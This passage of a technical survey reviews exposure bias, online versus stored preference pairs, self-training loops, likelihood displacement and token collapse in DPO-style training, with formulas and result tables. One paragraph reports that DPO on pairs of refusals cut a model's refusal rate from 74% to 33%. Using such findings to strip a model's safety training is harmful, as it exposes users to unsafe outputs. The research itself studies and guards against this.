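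*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019; later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*) traces the concern about exposure bias to two proposals that first appeared in 2015. Bengio and colleagues introduced scheduled sampling, which replaces some tokens in the training prefixes with the model's own predictions. Ranzato and colleagues introduced sequence-level training, which applies reinforcement learning to text that the model generates. PPO-based RLHF and GRPO also train on the model's own text, so exposure bias is mainly a concern for supervised fine-tuning and for preference training on stored pairs.

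Scheduled sampling changes the prefix but keeps the original target, which may no longer fit. If the data contain "The capital of France is Paris" and the model replaces "France" with "Italy", training still teaches it to write "Paris". Feng, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested a variant that replaced tokens with probability 0.5. A GPT-3.5 judge preferred the resulting OpenLlama 3B model's answers to the dataset's in 27% of cases, compared with about 50 to 52% after ordinary training.

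### From one wrong token to many

Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability ε at each of L positions when the prefix comes from the data. If mistakes had no aftereffects, a response would contain Lε wrong tokens on average. In the worst case, the first mistake makes every later token wrong as well, and the total grows with the square of the length. The usual bounds come from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions:

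Lε ≤ expected number of wrong tokens ≤ L²ε

With L = 300 and ε = 0.001, a response has on average 0.3 wrong tokens if mistakes have no aftereffects, about 3 if the model recovers after ten tokens, and about 41 in the worst case. Doubling the length to 600 tokens raises the worst case to 149 but only doubles the number for the model that recovers. Quadratic growth therefore depends on assuming that the model doesn't recover.

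Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, measured how error accumulates in GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. They used a copy fine-tuned on Wikipedia text as a stand-in for a perfect model and generated texts of up to 512 tokens from 20,000 prompts. The accumulated error grew almost quadratically with length, but the total was only 39% above the level without accumulation when they sampled at temperature 1, and 61% above it with greedy decoding. In the worst case, the total would have been hundreds of times the level without accumulation.

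Greedy decoding also produced far more repetition than sampling from the same model, so the decoding method must explain much of the degeneration that Arora and colleagues link to exposure bias. Another weakness is that the predictions of their stand-in for a perfect writer may be unreliable on the repetitive text that GPT-2 produces.

### Error growth without a change of prefix

In principle, teacher forcing has the right target. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between whole texts from the data and whole texts from the model is a sum over positions:

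KL(p_data ‖ π) = Σ_t E[ KL( p_data(· | h_t) ‖ π(· | h_t) ) ], with the prefixes h_t drawn from the data

If this sum is close to zero, the model's texts have nearly the same distribution as the data, and so do the prefixes it writes for itself. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) concludes that error growth is not a fundamental limit of next-token training, and that failures in practice probably come from the architecture, the data or the optimisation. The guarantee requires a model that can match the data. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies models that cannot do so with any parameter setting, and finds limits on how far any efficient algorithm can reduce the resulting error growth.

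*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which errors grow even though the prefixes play no part. In a version with texts of 100 tokens, each 0 or 1, the model has one parameter, θ, between 0 and 1. For 99% of prompts the right text is a series of fair coin flips, and for 1% it is all ones. Setting θ to 0 gets the common prompts exactly right and fails only on the rare ones. But a text of all ones adds to the loss at each of its 100 tokens, which pushes θ to 1. On the common prompts, each token is then a 1 with probability 0.525 instead of 0.5.

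The bias is hard to notice in one token but detectable over a whole text. In this example, the error of the best θ shrinks towards zero as texts get longer, while the error of the trained θ does not. Training on the model's own prefixes would not help, because no token depends on the ones before it. Errors that accumulate in long texts are therefore not proof of exposure bias.

### How well models recover

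He and colleagues tested for exposure bias by training a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles and having it continue prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, some from real articles and some that it had written itself. If exposure bias were serious, the real prefixes should have led to clearly better continuations, and the advantage should have grown with prefix length. Automatic measures of quality and variety differed by about 1% at most, and the gap did not widen noticeably. With 60-token prefixes, human raters gave the continuations an average quality of 3.61 out of 5 after real text and 3.59 after the model's own.

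Shuffling the words of the real prefixes hurt quality more. Continuations of intact prefixes scored 6 to 10% higher than those of shuffled prefixes on BLEU, which measures the overlap of short phrases with reference texts. But the difference shrank as the continuations got longer, so the errors did not accumulate. This may be consistent with the GPT-2 measurements. If the excess error rises steadily to 39% over about 500 tokens, it is only about 5% over the first 60, which would be easy to miss in the shorter tests.

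Models can become resistant to damaged text without being trained on it. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers only on clean number sequences and found that they often predicted the right continuation after some of the numbers had been deleted or replaced. Accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of positions were damaged, but after further training on moderately damaged sequences, it took damage to 90% of positions to produce the same drop. These experiments, and similar ones on models with up to 32 billion parameters, damaged the prompt, whereas exposure bias concerns a model's own earlier output.

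Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, changed that output directly. Models had to keep a running total over many turns, looking up one number at a time from a list in the prompt. The researchers put wrong totals into the record of each model's earlier answers. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, including for models with more than 200 billion parameters.

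Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made these models less likely to continue a pattern, or that each turn was more independent because the software removed earlier reasoning from the history. Removing reasoning between turns would not protect a model from its own earlier errors within one long chain of reasoning.

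Reasoning models have trouble recovering from the openings of failed answers. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) took failed answers to questions from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and kept the first 15% of each. Models with 7 to 32 billion parameters scored nearly 20 percentage points lower when they continued from these openings than when they started afresh, though the test used only ten questions per model. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), Qwen3 4B often recovered when it continued from an early point in its failed AIME 2026 answers, but in the examples shown, its success rate dropped sharply when it continued from later points.

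The models had written these openings themselves, so they were not necessarily unfamiliar. An unpromising approach to a hard problem also lowers anyone's chance of solving it. The results show that recovery is limited, but not how much of the limit is due to exposure bias rather than ordinary difficulty.

Models with heavily compressed weights provide stronger evidence that the source of the prefixes matters. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reduced the weights of Qwen3 0.6B to an average of 2.79 bits and retrained it to imitate a full-precision model on stored text. On a set of 200 mathematics problems, 70% of the compressed model's answers ended in repeated phrases, compared with 12% for the uncompressed model. A second stage of training gave the compressed model feedback on text it had written itself. This reduced the repetition rate to 17% and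 raised accuracy from 10.4% to 24.2%. More training on stored text helped much less across the models in the study. However, the second stage also rewarded correct answers, so the prefixes were not the only difference.

### Stored, sampled and refreshed pairs

In preference training, the responses in a pair can come from other models, from the starting model, or from the current model as training proceeds. The choice would not affect DPO's ideal optimum, but a real dataset covers very few of the possible responses, so it matters whether the pairs resemble what the model will write.

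Papers use "offline" and "online" inconsistently. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) calls pairs "online" if the starting model wrote them, even if nobody refreshes them later. It compared such pairs with a fixed counselling dataset, using the same DPO settings. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the model's own pairs gave a consistently higher win rate. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they only matched the best result from the fixed dataset, but performance was steadier. Training on the fixed dataset first improved that model and then made it worse. A single round of sampling still did much worse than repeated rounds.

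*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most complete comparison. Its "offline" pairs also came from the starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In online DPO, the current model wrote new responses for every update. In semi-online DPO, a copy of the model, updated every 5, 10 or 100 steps, wrote them. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each pair had a random correct response and a random incorrect one. For general instructions, a reward model picked the best and worst responses to 1,000 prompts from real users. In the table, GPT-4o is the judge for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

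| Training | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | NuminaMath accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval 2 length-controlled win rate (%) | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
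| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Refreshing the responses helped, most on AlpacaEval 2, where online DPO scored 23 points higher than offline DPO. How often the researchers refreshed them mattered much less. In mathematics, responses from a copy of the model up to 100 steps old worked as well as new ones, with differences close to the margin of error. On general instructions, though, the same 100-step interval made training unstable. Online DPO and GRPO had similar scores, which suggests that fresh data mattered more than the choice between the two losses.

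It is less certain that better prefixes produced the improvement. Refreshing also supplies new comparisons, and as the model improves, these contain better responses than it could write at the start. In the instruction runs, one pass through the 1,000 prompts took about 32 of the 1,500 training steps. Offline DPO presumably reused the same pairs about 47 times, while online DPO used new responses and labels on each pass. Choosing the best checkpoint limits the damage from overfitting but does not equalize the amount of data. A fairer control would keep sampling new pairs from the starting model throughout training.

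Results from Feng and colleagues also suggest that training on the model's own text is not enough. Their method treats the dataset's answer as chosen and several other texts as rejected. With OpenLlama 3B, using the model's own texts as the rejected ones gave a win rate of 56.0% against the dataset's answers. Using artificial texts, such as truncated answers or answers to other prompts, gave 57.6%, though with five times as many training steps. Ranking the rejected texts by their similarity to the dataset's answer raised the win rate to 64.3% for the model's own texts and 60.8% for the artificial ones. The ranking therefore contributed more than the source of the texts.

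### What fresh samples leave unsolved

Sampling from the current model changes which prefixes appear in training, but each response still gets one label. In the mathematics runs, a correct solution could contain a false step that did not affect the answer, and training would reinforce that step along with the rest. Training would also discourage the sound steps in an incorrect solution, even if the only error was in the last line.

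Averaging over many samples can reveal which tokens matter, but slowly. If one word raises the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 60%, it would take about 200 responses with that word and 200 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors. Training can pool evidence across similar prompts, but there may be very little evidence about an unusual word choice that matters in only one kind of problem.

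Training on fresh responses also gives the model little practice with situations it seldom reaches. As a model improves on a set of problems, it fails less often and has fewer chances to learn how to recover from mistakes. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) therefore has the model continue from prefixes of failed answers. Prefixes that the current model would rarely write are useful for this purpose.

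Feedback can also become less reliable on a model's own text. *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher. The paper argues that the teacher gives poor guidance once the student's reasoning has gone wrong, and notes that the teacher assigns lower probabilities to the student's tokens than the student does. This is weak evidence, because the average log-probability gap on the student's samples is a KL divergence, which is never negative for any pair of models. The concern is still reasonable, since there may be no good advice on how to continue from a false premise. The paper's method goes back to a point before the error and has the teacher continue from there, which improved average reasoning performance by about 3%.

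Fresh samples also do not correct a reward that leaves something out. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model with online DPO on general instructions, its MATH-500 score fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on math and general instructions together avoided the drop.

### When a model keeps learning from its own samples

If each new model supplies the responses for the next round, small preferences can build up. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analysed such loops for Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that works with win rates instead of Bradley–Terry rewards. For one prompt, let W(i) be the chance that response i beats a response drawn from the sampling distribution. With β as the strength of the KL penalty (the paper uses its inverse), each round of training gives

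π_new(i) ∝ π_ref(i) exp( W(i) / β )

Two settings control the loop. The first, λ, is the share of comparison responses that come from the current model; the rest come from a fixed source. The second, α, determines how closely the reference model follows the current one. At α = 0 the loop keeps the original reference model, and at α = 1 each round uses the previous round's model as its reference.

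When a loop with α below 1 settles, the result is the same as training against the original reference model throughout with a penalty of β(1 − α). An α of 0.9 therefore makes the penalty ten times weaker. Suppose one of two responses wins 60% of comparisons, and the original reference model chooses them equally often. With β = 0.5 and a fixed reference, the better response ends up with a probability of 0.55. With α = 0.9, its probability is 0.88. With α = 1, its advantage grows in every round, and after 50 rounds its probability is above 0.9999, although 40% of the comparisons still favour the other response.

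The general result holds for any number of responses, provided they have a consistent ranking in which a response's advantage over a rival doesn't shrink as the rival gets worse. At α = 1, the policy always collapses to a single response. At lower values of α, the original reference prevents complete collapse, but the policy can come arbitrarily close to it as λ / (β(1 − α)) grows.

Preferences can also form a cycle, where A usually beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The Bradley–Terry model rules this out, but it can happen when people weigh several qualities differently. If each response wins with probability 1/2 + a against the next, and the fixed sources treat all three equally, the loop oscillates when

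α² + a²λ² / (3β²) > 1

Suppose each win has a probability of 70%, so a = 0.2, and all samples come from the current model. With β = 0.1, the second term is 1.33, and the policy's most probable response keeps changing even with a fixed reference. With β = 0.5, the policy oscillates only if α is above 0.97. If half of the samples come from a fixed source instead, the policy with β = 0.1 oscillates only if α is above 0.82.

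These results assume that every round reaches its exact optimum, but real training takes many small steps and may stop early. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* uses simulations with four responses per prompt rather than training a language model. It uses human ratings to construct 4,924 sets of consistently ranked preferences and 118 sets with cycles. Larger values of α and λ / β led to more concentrated policies in the consistent sets and stronger oscillation in the cyclic ones. Each comparison was based on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness. This random choice can itself create cycles, so the simulations don't show how common cycles are in real users' preferences.

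Keeping the original reference model can make training less stable. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, online DPO was more likely to collapse into very short responses, with lower rewards, when the reference model stayed fixed. They suspect this was because the model tended to write either very short or very long responses. The IPO analysis doesn't cover this instability because it treats each response as a single choice and ignores its length.

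## Why ranking can improve while generated text gets worse

The losses in DPO, SimPO and most of their variants depend only on the difference between two responses' scores, so training can widen that difference while making both responses less probable and other text more probable. Using fresh samples doesn't remove this weakness. Ranking accuracy, the usual check, has the same weakness because it only measures how often a model scores the better of two unseen responses higher.

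### A margin fixes only a difference

If the log-probabilities of both responses fall by another 20, the DPO loss and the ranking of the pair stay the same, but the chosen response becomes about 485 million times less probable.

A joint fall in log-probability may still be harmless, depending on its size per token and on which tokens gain probability. The logarithms are natural, so their unit is the nat, and a fall of 1 nat divides a probability by about 2.7. A fall of 10 nats spread evenly over 200 tokens makes each token only about 5% less probable, while a fall of 10 nats per token would divide each token's probability by about 22,000.

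### Where the lost probability goes

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term likelihood displacement for training that lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. It calls the displacement benign if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. Both kinds occurred in models trained with DPO on a single prompt and one-token responses. In the benign case, "Yes" was preferred over "No", and Llama 3 8B's probability for "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, but the tokens that gained included "yes" in lower case. In the catastrophic case, "No" was preferred over "Never", and OLMo 1B's probability for "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 while "Yes" gained.

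The reason is that the network's last layer computes each token's logit by multiplying the final hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the prefix, by that token's output vector. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. For example, if each vector is a single number, −2 for "Yes", 2 for "No" and 3 for "Never", and "No" is chosen over "Never", the direction is 2 − 3 = −1. Starting from a hidden state of 0, where all three words are equally probable, one step to −1 gives logits of 2, −2 and −3. "No" now leads "Never" by 1, as the loss requires, but "Yes" has a probability of 0.98.

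For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the CHES score. If H_c and H_r are the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and the rejected response, it is

CHES = H_c · H_r − ‖H_c‖²

Researchers trained models on groups of 512 response pairs from UltraFeedback that differed in score. Chosen responses lost more probability as the score rose, and gained probability when the score was low. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the loss in probability.

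Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each of a set of unsafe prompts from Llama 3 8B Instruct and labelled refusals as better. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal over another. After DPO, the share of training prompts that the model refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma 2B, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. This is strong evidence of harm, but the two responses in these pairs were unusually alike. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction training, because DPO performs so well there.

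**Linked gradients.** Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain why the two probabilities tend to move together. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. A small DPO step changes the log-probabilities by approximately

chosen: C ( ‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r )

rejected: C ( g_c · g_r − ‖g_r‖² )

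where C is a positive number. The researchers call this coupling gradient entanglement. If ‖g_c‖² is 1, ‖g_r‖² is 4 and the product g_c · g_r is 1.5, the chosen response changes by −0.5C and the rejected one by −2.5C. Both fall, and the margin grows by 2C. If the chosen gradient is the larger one, both can rise, which is a problem when the purpose of training is to stop a model from giving the rejected answer.

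Words that the two responses share can cause the fall. If the chosen response is "Positive sentiment" and the rejected response is "Negative sentiment", DPO raises the probability of "sentiment" after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative". Because the prefixes are similar, each update also affects the probability of "sentiment" after the other prefix. If "sentiment" was less probable after "Negative" than after "Positive", the downward update is stronger and the word becomes less probable after both. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which the responses differ in one token. In that model, tokens before the difference keep their probability, the chosen response's differing token becomes more probable, and every shared token after it becomes less probable.

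Their experiments with GPT-2 partly fit the pattern. The chosen response gained probability when the responses were single words. When the two responses shared an ending, the chosen one lost probability, and it lost more when the ending was longer. The formulas above predict a gain in those cases, and the researchers suspect that the approximation is too loose.

They also prove that a chosen one-word response gains probability when training changes only the last layer and the hidden states stay fixed. This is consistent with the displacement experiments with "Yes" and "No", because training also changes the hidden states there, which shifts the probabilities of other words.

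*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) uses the softmax function to explain squeezing. When training pushes down a rejected token r with step size η, it lowers that token's logit by η(1 − p_r) and raises the logit of every other token a by ηp_a, where p is the current probability. The logits of already probable tokens therefore rise the most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and the last one is rejected. A step of η = 1 changes them to about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The rejected token loses only about 0.008, so most of the leading token's gain comes from the two middle tokens.

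At a prefix that both responses share, the upward push on the chosen token cancels this effect, and only the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens change. Squeezing can begin only after the responses diverge. It is also stronger when the rejected token is improbable, so it mainly affects training on stored responses from other sources. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) similarly attributes squeezing in models that process images to "easy negatives", for which the loss is small but the gradient can still be too large.

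Ren and Sutherland tracked many kinds of response during DPO training on stored pairs, including rephrased versions of the chosen and rejected ones, and all of them lost probability. The most probable next token at each position of the chosen response gained probability, with the total log-probability of these tokens rising from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability explains why some models repeat phrases, but they did not test that link directly.

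They address this by fine-tuning the model on both responses before DPO, so that the rejected one is no longer improbable. This made the model slightly worse at first. But after four passes of DPO, its answers beat those from the standard procedure in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

Distinguishing squeezing from likelihood displacement is useful, although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* uses both terms for the same effect. Likelihood displacement is an outcome in which the chosen response becomes less probable. Gradient entanglement explains how an update to the rejected response can cause that fall. Under squeezing, the probability should move to whatever the model already favoured, but the geometry of the output vectors can send it to a word with the opposite meaning.

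### Collapse onto one token

A model can also end up repeating a token that it almost never used before training. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, found this with a loss that ranks lists of responses:

L = −Σ_k log [ exp(β s(y_k)) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(β s(y_j)) ]

Here y_1 is the best response in the list, y_2 the next best and so on, and s is a response's average log-probability per token. With two responses, this is SimPO's loss without the target margin. The main experiment trained Llama 2 7B on 5,383 lists of four responses about driving, ranked by how serious their physical consequences would be. The trained model gave the best response the highest score on 99.5% of 600 unseen lists, but 96% of its samples were degenerate. Measured along rejected responses, 89% of the probability that other tokens had lost since training began had gone to the fragment "textt".

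The same training made 14 of 17 base models collapse, although some needed up to six times as many steps. Twelve of them settled on a single token, while Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 2 9B cycled through forms of "collision" or "crash". Squeezing doesn't explain these results, because the tokens that took over typically started 17 to 39 nats below the base model's most likely tokens.

#### A shift shared by both responses

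Li and colleagues compared the hidden states of the trained and base models at each position of the rejected responses. They split the change into a part common to all positions and a remainder:

h_t − h_t^base = b + r_t

The average change b is the common-mode offset. It pointed in nearly the same direction for different prompts. The offsets of chosen and rejected responses were also closely aligned, with a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. Multiplying b by the output vectors gives the amount b adds to each token's logit. In models that collapsed onto a single token, b raised that token's logit the most.

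Such a shift has little effect on the ranking loss because it lowers both scores almost equally. When the researchers added the driving model's offset to the base model, the chosen responses lost 65.1 nats per token and the rejected ones 65.2. Four experiments then tested whether the offset causes the collapse:

- **Keeping it.** With only b added to the base model's hidden states, the collapse token came first at nearly every position. With only the remainder r_t added, it rarely did.
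- **Hiding it.** A procedure called centring subtracts b from the hidden states before computing the rejected responses' scores, so the loss no longer rewards an offset that lowers them. The driving model then did not collapse, though most of the offset's length remained.
- **Injecting it.** Adding b to an untrained base model made the collapse token dominate on every unseen prompt. Random shifts of equal length did not. After the researchers removed the part of b that pointed at this token, the model collapsed onto a different one.
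- **Removing it.** Subtracting half of the offset's effect on the logits of the collapsed model reduced degenerate greedy samples from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. Correcting only the collapse token's logit left 22% degenerate.

Together these tests are good evidence that the offset causes the collapse and that the particular token is incidental. Removing the offset restored ordinary text but did not produce the answer format that training was supposed to teach.

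An offset is not a fault in itself, since fine-tuning on the best responses alone also produced one without a collapse. The risk depends on whether the offset raises one token far enough to overtake the base model's most likely token. Li and colleagues define the dose as the token's gain divided by the gap it must close. Across 510 training snapshots, no token took over most positions while the median dose was below 1. A dose above 1 did not always cause a collapse; Llama 3.2 3B reached 2.75 without one. In seven of nine models, the eventual collapse token was among the eight tokens that the offset raised most before it took over, in one case 1,200 steps earlier. Developers could therefore use the offset as a warning.

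#### Why standard DPO did not collapse

Losses differ in how large the margin between the chosen and rejected responses must be before their updates become negligible. For the ranking loss, the margin must be about 5/β nats per token, which Li and colleagues call the loss's demand. With their β of 0.12, this is 42 nats, so the chosen response's tokens would have to be, on average, more than a billion billion times as probable as the rejected response's. Log-probabilities cannot rise above zero, so training can approach such a margin only by lowering the rejected response's probability for as long as training lasts.

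DPO at β = 0.1 needs a margin of about 50 nats over the whole response, or only 0.3 nats per token for an average UltraFeedback response of 182 tokens. The table compares losses on UltraFeedback pairs. The last column shows how often a reward model scored the trained model's samples higher than the starting model's.

| Loss and starting model | Training length | Demand (nats per token) | Median dose | Degenerate samples (%) | Preferred to starting model (%) |
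|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking, Llama 2 7B | 1× | 42 | 1.92 | 99 | 25 |
| Same, with a reference model | 1× | 42 | 1.91 | 99 | 26 |
| SimPO, Llama 2 7B, all parameters trained | 1× | 2.4 | 0.33 | 0.7 | 10 |
| Same | 3× | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80 | 7 |
| SimPO, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 1× | 3.0 | 0.15 | 1.3 | 63 |
| Same | 3× | 3.0 | 0.19 | 0 | 34 |
| DPO, Llama 2 7B | 1× | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3 | 68 |
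| Same | 3× | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1 | 66 |

Summing over the whole response protects DPO from generation collapse by spreading a limited margin across many tokens. The reference model does not provide this protection, since adding one to the ranking loss did not help. The loss that failed averaged over tokens, which counts against the idea that whole-response scores cause the collapse.

The 14 collapses in 17 models occurred in an extreme setting. The experiments used a β about one-twentieth of SimPO's usual value, and most runs started from base models without the usual fine-tuning. In the two runs that started from a fine-tuned model, SimPO did not collapse, although its samples got worse with longer training. Outside the main settings, each result comes from a single random seed.

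High demand does not always lead to collapse either. TBPO's updates never shrink below half their initial strength, so its demand has no limit. Yet its published models improved on benchmarks and produced varied text. The length of training presumably matters as much as where the loss would eventually stop.

#### Ranking accuracy and the quality of samples

Across 17 runs with Llama 2 on UltraFeedback, Li and colleagues found that runs that ranked unseen pairs more accurately tended to produce samples that a reward model scored above the base model's less often. The correlation was −0.78, and it was −0.79 with a second reward model.

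Most of this correlation comes from the contrast between two groups. Six runs, which used DPO or included a likelihood term on the chosen response, had accuracies of 63 to 66% and won 52 to 68% of comparisons. The other 11 had accuracies of 67 to 76% and won only 6 to 26%. Losses that push harder are better at separating chosen from rejected responses, but they damage the text more. The correlation is good evidence that ranking accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between losses, although the judges were models. It does not mean that a small gain in accuracy under one method makes its text worse.

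### Updates that fade too early

DPO can also reduce its weight on a pair while the policy still favours the rejected response. This can happen when the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, because the weight shrinks once the policy does better than the reference model. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*.

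Let Δ be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the policy, and Δ_ref the same difference under the reference model. With β = 1, Δ_ref = −3 and Δ = −1, the policy still favours the rejected response, but it has improved on the reference model by 2. DPO's weight on the pair is then σ(−2), or 0.119. The proposed method, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), treats a negative Δ_ref as zero:

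L_HyPO = −E log σ( β [Δ − max(0, Δ_ref)] )

The weight in the example becomes σ(1) = 0.731, and it falls below 0.5 only when the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. When Δ_ref is not negative, the loss is the same as DPO's. Δ_ref was negative for about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs, even with a reference model already trained with SimPO. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, HyPO's scores were on average 41.2% higher than DPO's in relative terms.

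That is a large gain for a one-line change, but "premature" applies only if the goal differs from DPO's, because DPO's optimal policy can give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. Length also affects Δ_ref, since a reference model may do this just because the rejected response is shorter.

HyPO also doesn't prevent the probabilities of both responses from falling together, and it requires a larger improvement on the pairs it changes. With β = 0.1 and Δ_ref = −30, DPO's updates become negligible once the policy's margin between the two responses exceeds the reference model's by about 50 nats, while HyPO's continue until the difference reaches about 80. For a 182-token response, 80 nats is less than half a nat per token, far below the level at which the ranking loss caused collapse. It therefore seems possible to train for a larger margin than DPO does without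 much risk of collapse.

### Remedies that fix absolute probability

The simplest way to stop the chosen response's log-probability from falling is to add a likelihood term, −λ log π(y_c | x), to the loss. The loss then rises when both responses' log-probabilities fall by the same amount. The term also strengthens the update along the chosen gradient. In the earlier example of linked gradients, the chosen response fell by 0.5C. If the coefficient on its gradient doubled, the chosen response would rise by 0.5C, and the rejected response would still fall, by C. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues found that losses with such terms consistently raised the chosen responses' log-probability in experiments on summarising Reddit posts. The term also prevented the fall in refusals in the safety experiment, though removing similar pairs raised refusals more.

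DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the chosen response falls below its probability under the reference model. With M as DPO's margin, the loss is

L = −E log σ( M − λ max(0, log [π_ref(y_c | x) / π(y_c | x)]) )

The penalty is inside the logistic function, so a large enough fall in the rejected response's likelihood can still offset it. A likelihood term outside the function avoids this problem.

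Li and colleagues keep the likelihood term and add centring and a penalty on the offset. One version of the penalty limits the offset's length, and another limits the largest boost the offset gives to any token. They compared the second version with other remedies by training Llama 2 on the driving lists for three times the usual number of steps. One of those remedies, N-DPO, keeps average log-probabilities near those of the reference model.

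| Remedy | Lost probability that went to one token (%) | Degenerate samples (%) | Pairwise ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood term only | 71 | 2 | 0.97 |
| N-DPO | 78 | 18 | 0.96 |
| DPO-Positive | 81 | 24 | 0.96 |
| Likelihood term, centring and offset penalty | 20 | 6–12 | 0.95 |

The token that gained most was an ordinary one in the last row and a rare one in the other three. Yet the likelihood term alone produced the fewest degenerate samples. A likelihood term can move the collapse to positions after the end of the answer, where it has no effect and a reader may never notice it. The extra controls improve the distribution, but this comparison doesn't show that they improve the visible text.

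The results on UltraFeedback support the same conclusion. The likelihood term alone won 64% of comparisons with the base model, and the full method won 65%. The full method won 52% with a weaker likelihood term, and centring with an offset penalty but no likelihood term won only 17%. Keeping the chosen response probable therefore seems to contribute most to quality. The offset penalty is more useful when developers have another reason to keep a loss with a high demand. For example, ranking whole lists taught models to order the rejected responses correctly, which training on pairs did not do on the driving data.

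#### When the chosen response should fall

All these remedies assume that the chosen response is worth copying. *StalePO* deals with a case where it isn't. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, wanted to improve a translation model with 120 billion parameters, using corrections that people had made to the output of older systems. The corrected translations had a better style but were otherwise often worse than what the new model already wrote. Their loss therefore encourages both responses to fall and protects a third, y_b, which the new model wrote before training:

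L_StalePO = σ(R_c) − σ(R_c − R_r) + λ max(0, log [π_ref(y_b | x) / π(y_b | x)])

R_c and R_r are the scores of the corrected and uncorrected translations, with

R(y) = β ( log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + α D(y) )

D is the KL divergence used in TDPO, summed over every prefix of the response. The first term of the loss pushes the corrected translation down, and the second keeps it above the uncorrected one. The last term acts only if the model's own translation becomes less probable than it was at the start of training.

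On translation from English into Hindi, the researchers measured the change in the share of segments that passed all seven quality checks:

| Method | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| DPO | −0.4 |
| Per-token KL only (TDPO) | +0.5 |
| Downward push only | +0.6 |
| Protection of the model's own translation only | −0.2 |
| Downward push and protection | +7.4 |
| All three (StalePO) | +14.9 |

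Professional translators confirmed the improvement, with a gain of 13.8 points on a smaller sample. The automated checks showed a gain of 4.6 points for Turkish. The share of Hindi segments that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points, mostly because of minor untranslated passages.

Dhaipule and colleagues state that all three parts are necessary, but two of them alone achieved half the gain. The table also has no version with protection and the per-token KL but without the downward push. They expect the KL term to stop probability from concentrating on a few tokens, which is plausible, but they measured translation quality rather than variety or collapse. Their clearest result is that a drop in the chosen response's probability can be part of successful training, provided that the loss specifies which text should stay probable.

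## Guiding each token with a reward meant for whole responses

Developers can also use a reward model to influence which tokens a language model generates, without changing the language model's weights. This avoids the cost of fine-tuning and lets one language model serve users with different preferences. But the reward model must guide the choice of each token before the response is finished, and it has usually been trained only on finished responses.

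### The right score for the next token

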